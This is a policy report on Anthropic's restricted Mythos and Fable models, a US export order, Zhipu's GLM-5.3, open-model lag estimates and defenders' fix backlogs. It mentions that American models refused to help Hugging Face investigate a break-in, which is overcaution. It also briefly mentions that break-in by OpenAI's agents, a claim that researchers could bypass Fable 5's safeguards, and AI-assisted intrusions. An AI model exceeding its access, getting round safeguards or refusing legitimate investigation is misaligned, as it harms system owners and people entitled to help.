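Anthropic said in its 22 May update that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. Eighteen days later it considered its new safeguards good enough to sell Fable 5, which it had built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. The US government took over the decision three days after that.

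### The export order

The order reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon. An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and access the underlying hacking abilities, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic replied that the method worked in only one narrow case. It added that the same method could get similar help from GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

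The government's legal case was uncertain. The order relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on a rule meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. The Commerce Department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

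On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It did not restore access to Fable 5. For those last few days, the government was choosing Anthropic's customers. Also on 26 June, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was offering its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

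The department lifted the order after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic and the government had already fought over who controls how a model is used. The Pentagon wanted to use AI "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote in a post quoted by Kahn that he couldn't tell whether the June order was meant to punish Anthropic or reflected an extreme view of national security.

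Other critics blamed Anthropic's publicity. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. But Anthropic could hardly ask 50 organisations to drop other work and fix their software without explaining how dangerous the model was, and that explanation gave officials a reason to step in.

Structured access also made the order easy to carry out, because the government had to write to only one company. On 16 June, while Fable 5 was switched off, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which foreigners could download freely.

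### GLM-5.3

In August, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, a model it considered too good at hacking to release immediately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had already found more than 2,400.

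Zhipu's approach was close to Anthropic's, but with a much shorter delay. Anthropic had found that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw discovered by Mythos Preview. At that rate, Zhipu's partners had about enough time for one round of fixes, which users would still have had to install. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

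GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary computer, but a criminal gang could rent suitable machines. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, though some were probably automatic or repeated.

In Zhipu's own tests, the model did slightly better than Fable 5 on one hacking benchmark and much worse on two others.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
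|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Make a program crash, given a description of a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build as powerful an exploit as possible from a known flaw | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Take full advantage of a known flaw (869 tasks) | 39 solved | 130 solved | 247 solved |

The main reason is that CyberGym has become too easy to separate the best models. All eight models in Zhipu's comparison scored between 77% and 85%. Epoch AI thinks at least 5% of the tasks have descriptions too vague to solve as intended, and suspects that the highest realistic score is below 95%. Two models close to that limit can get the same score even if one is much more capable. On ExploitBench, which leaves more room to distinguish strong models, scores ranged from 24% to 78%.

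CyberGym also tests a fairly early step in an attack. Making a program crash shows that a flaw is real, but an attacker usually wants to control the program, and Fable 5 was much better at that than GLM-5.3. The comparison may even overstate how well GLM-5.3 performs relative to Fable 5, because Zhipu tested a form of Fable 5 that passes some requests to a weaker model. Zhipu's figures don't include Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

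### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually estimate how many months an open-weight model is behind by finding the oldest closed model that performs equally well and comparing the release dates. Their estimates differ because they test different skills and models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models in hacking ability, and got different results from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and another closed model released four months earlier. In simulated company networks, where models had to carry out an attack of up to 32 steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI had earlier estimated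 the lag at six to ten months, based on models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI puts the results of many tests on one scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points better should solve about 91% of them. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking but six months behind in general ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes another method, from Lyptus Research, which rates each model by how long a human would need for the hacking tasks it can do. Lyptus estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind.

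On Epoch AI's general index, open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. On its hacking index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each period. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. For models that act as agents, they took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. This suggests that followers are getting quicker. But the leaders keep working too, so a follower can match the first model of a period and still be far behind the newest.

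| Source | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Work as an agent | 4.8 and 6 months to match early leaders |

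GLM-5.3 was a much better model than GLM-5.2, but it was further behind in August than GLM-5.2 had been in June, probably because Anthropic's advance was so large. If GLM-5.3 was better than Opus 4.6, from February, but not as good as Mythos Preview, from April, a comparison of dates would still match it with a model from February or soon after. That meant a lag of four months in June and more than six by August. The measured lag will keep growing until an open model passes Mythos Preview, and then it will drop suddenly.

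If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open models lag the trend by four to seven months, open models would catch up with Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. But GLM-5.3 may already be close on at least one test. Zhipu measured 54% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview. Zhipu and CAISI used different set-ups, and Zhipu's score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's, so the real gap may be a little wider.

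Most of these figures probably understate the developer's lead, because they start from the day a closed model came out, and the developer may have had it for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, which would add about seven weeks. The lead may also look smaller than it is because developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, although the outside companies that run open models for such tests may make them perform worse than they should.

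A follower's model can also be much cheaper to use. AISI paid about $85 for one long attempt at a simulated attack with Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For an attacker who can try many targets, the low price may partly make up for a weaker model.

### What defenders fixed

Anthropic's restriction was supposed to give defenders time to fix their software. By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own products. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, put more than five times as many fixes as usual into its latest release. The partners could change their own code, but they did not publish how many of the flaws they had fixed.

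The evidence is better for open-source software, which other programs often depend on and volunteers often maintain. A post on Openwall (2026), a security site, reproduces Anthropic's public count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
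| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed more than three flaws a day between those dates, but Anthropic reported 21 new ones a day, so the backlog nearly tripled. At the same rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Another 30,000 or so possible flaws were still unchecked, and some will turn out to be false alarms.

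The pace of repairs depended on people, who have to reproduce each flaw, report it, write a fix and make sure that the fix breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By contrast, companies that used Claude Opus 4.7, whose release was not restricted, on their own code did not have to persuade volunteers to do the work, and they fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Some outside experts were unimpressed. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Late in the summer, Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the company's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Among the flaws whose ratings could be compared, Claude rated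 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a firm that sells data about software flaws, so he is partly a competitor, but anyone can check his figures against Anthropic's.

The severity ratings matter because the backlog is less alarming if half of it is minor. Even 629 fixes can protect many people if they are in widely used programs. One fix was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, where the flaw could have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

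### October 2026

In October researchers revealed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did. People who favour restricted access had hoped that defenders would learn of flaws first, as they did here.

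But news of the flaw leaked while researchers were still rushing to repair the damage, and hackers moved in, according to Simon and Roose's *AI found the flaw. Hackers found the leak* (2026). *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a group with suspected links to China used AI to help it take over 25 servers and break into a network affiliated with the US government. The defenders lost their lead because of the leak, regardless of how well anyone had guarded a model's weights.

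People soon called the month "Black October", as other serious flaws came to light, including one in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions. Cryptocurrency companies had large thefts long before AI could help with them, so this case alone is weak evidence about AI.

In a test that Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet delivered to users. Mozilla is among the best-prepared organisations because it had the help of Mythos Preview. If a free model can be used to attack people in the days before an update arrives, software makers have to deliver fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

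### Whether the restriction was worth it

Anthropic's restriction did delay criminals. If the company had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April without strong safeguards, any of them with a credit card could have used it. Instead, they had to wait until late August for an open-weight model with similar scores on some tests, and in October the best open model was still behind on Epoch AI's index. (The strangers who got in through a contractor in April did not have to wait, but they reportedly did no hacking.)

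The delay was probably more useful than the modest advance in finding flaws would imply, because Mythos Preview was most clearly better at building exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Older public models could already find many flaws, and defenders could use them too. A working exploit helps defenders somewhat, since it proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms, but defenders can often fix a flaw without one.

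Safeguards also hindered defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, American models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A model can't always distinguish an investigator from an intruder, since both may ask the same questions. Customer checks can help, but only if the developer completes them before an emergency.

It is harder to judge how much Anthropic's publicity encouraged imitation. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its ExploitBench score in about two months of further training. Axios reports that Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise. Zhipu says that the ability "developed faster than we expected" as it increased this training. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was widely known by then, which may have made this kind of training look worthwhile. But Chinese companies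 were already training their models to write better code, and a model that understands code well is likely to get better at attacking it. Without Anthropic's announcement, Zhipu might have done the same thing only a month or two later.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of unusual harm. After later events, he reconsidered the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He still largely stood by it but was nervous about it, and he thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive change in how everyone maintains software.

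GLM-5.3 was a weak test of Lambert's claim, because it was worse at building exploits than Mythos Preview's successors and came out after defenders had worked for more than four months. If Mythos Preview had been released openly in April, criminals would have had it before the Firefox and wolfSSL flaws were fixed. But October's attacks don't prove him wrong, since the attackers could have used closed models or older open ones. Lambert's stronger argument is that finding an exploit is only one step in a successful attack. Criminals also have to reach their victims and make money from them, and a better model may not help as much with that.
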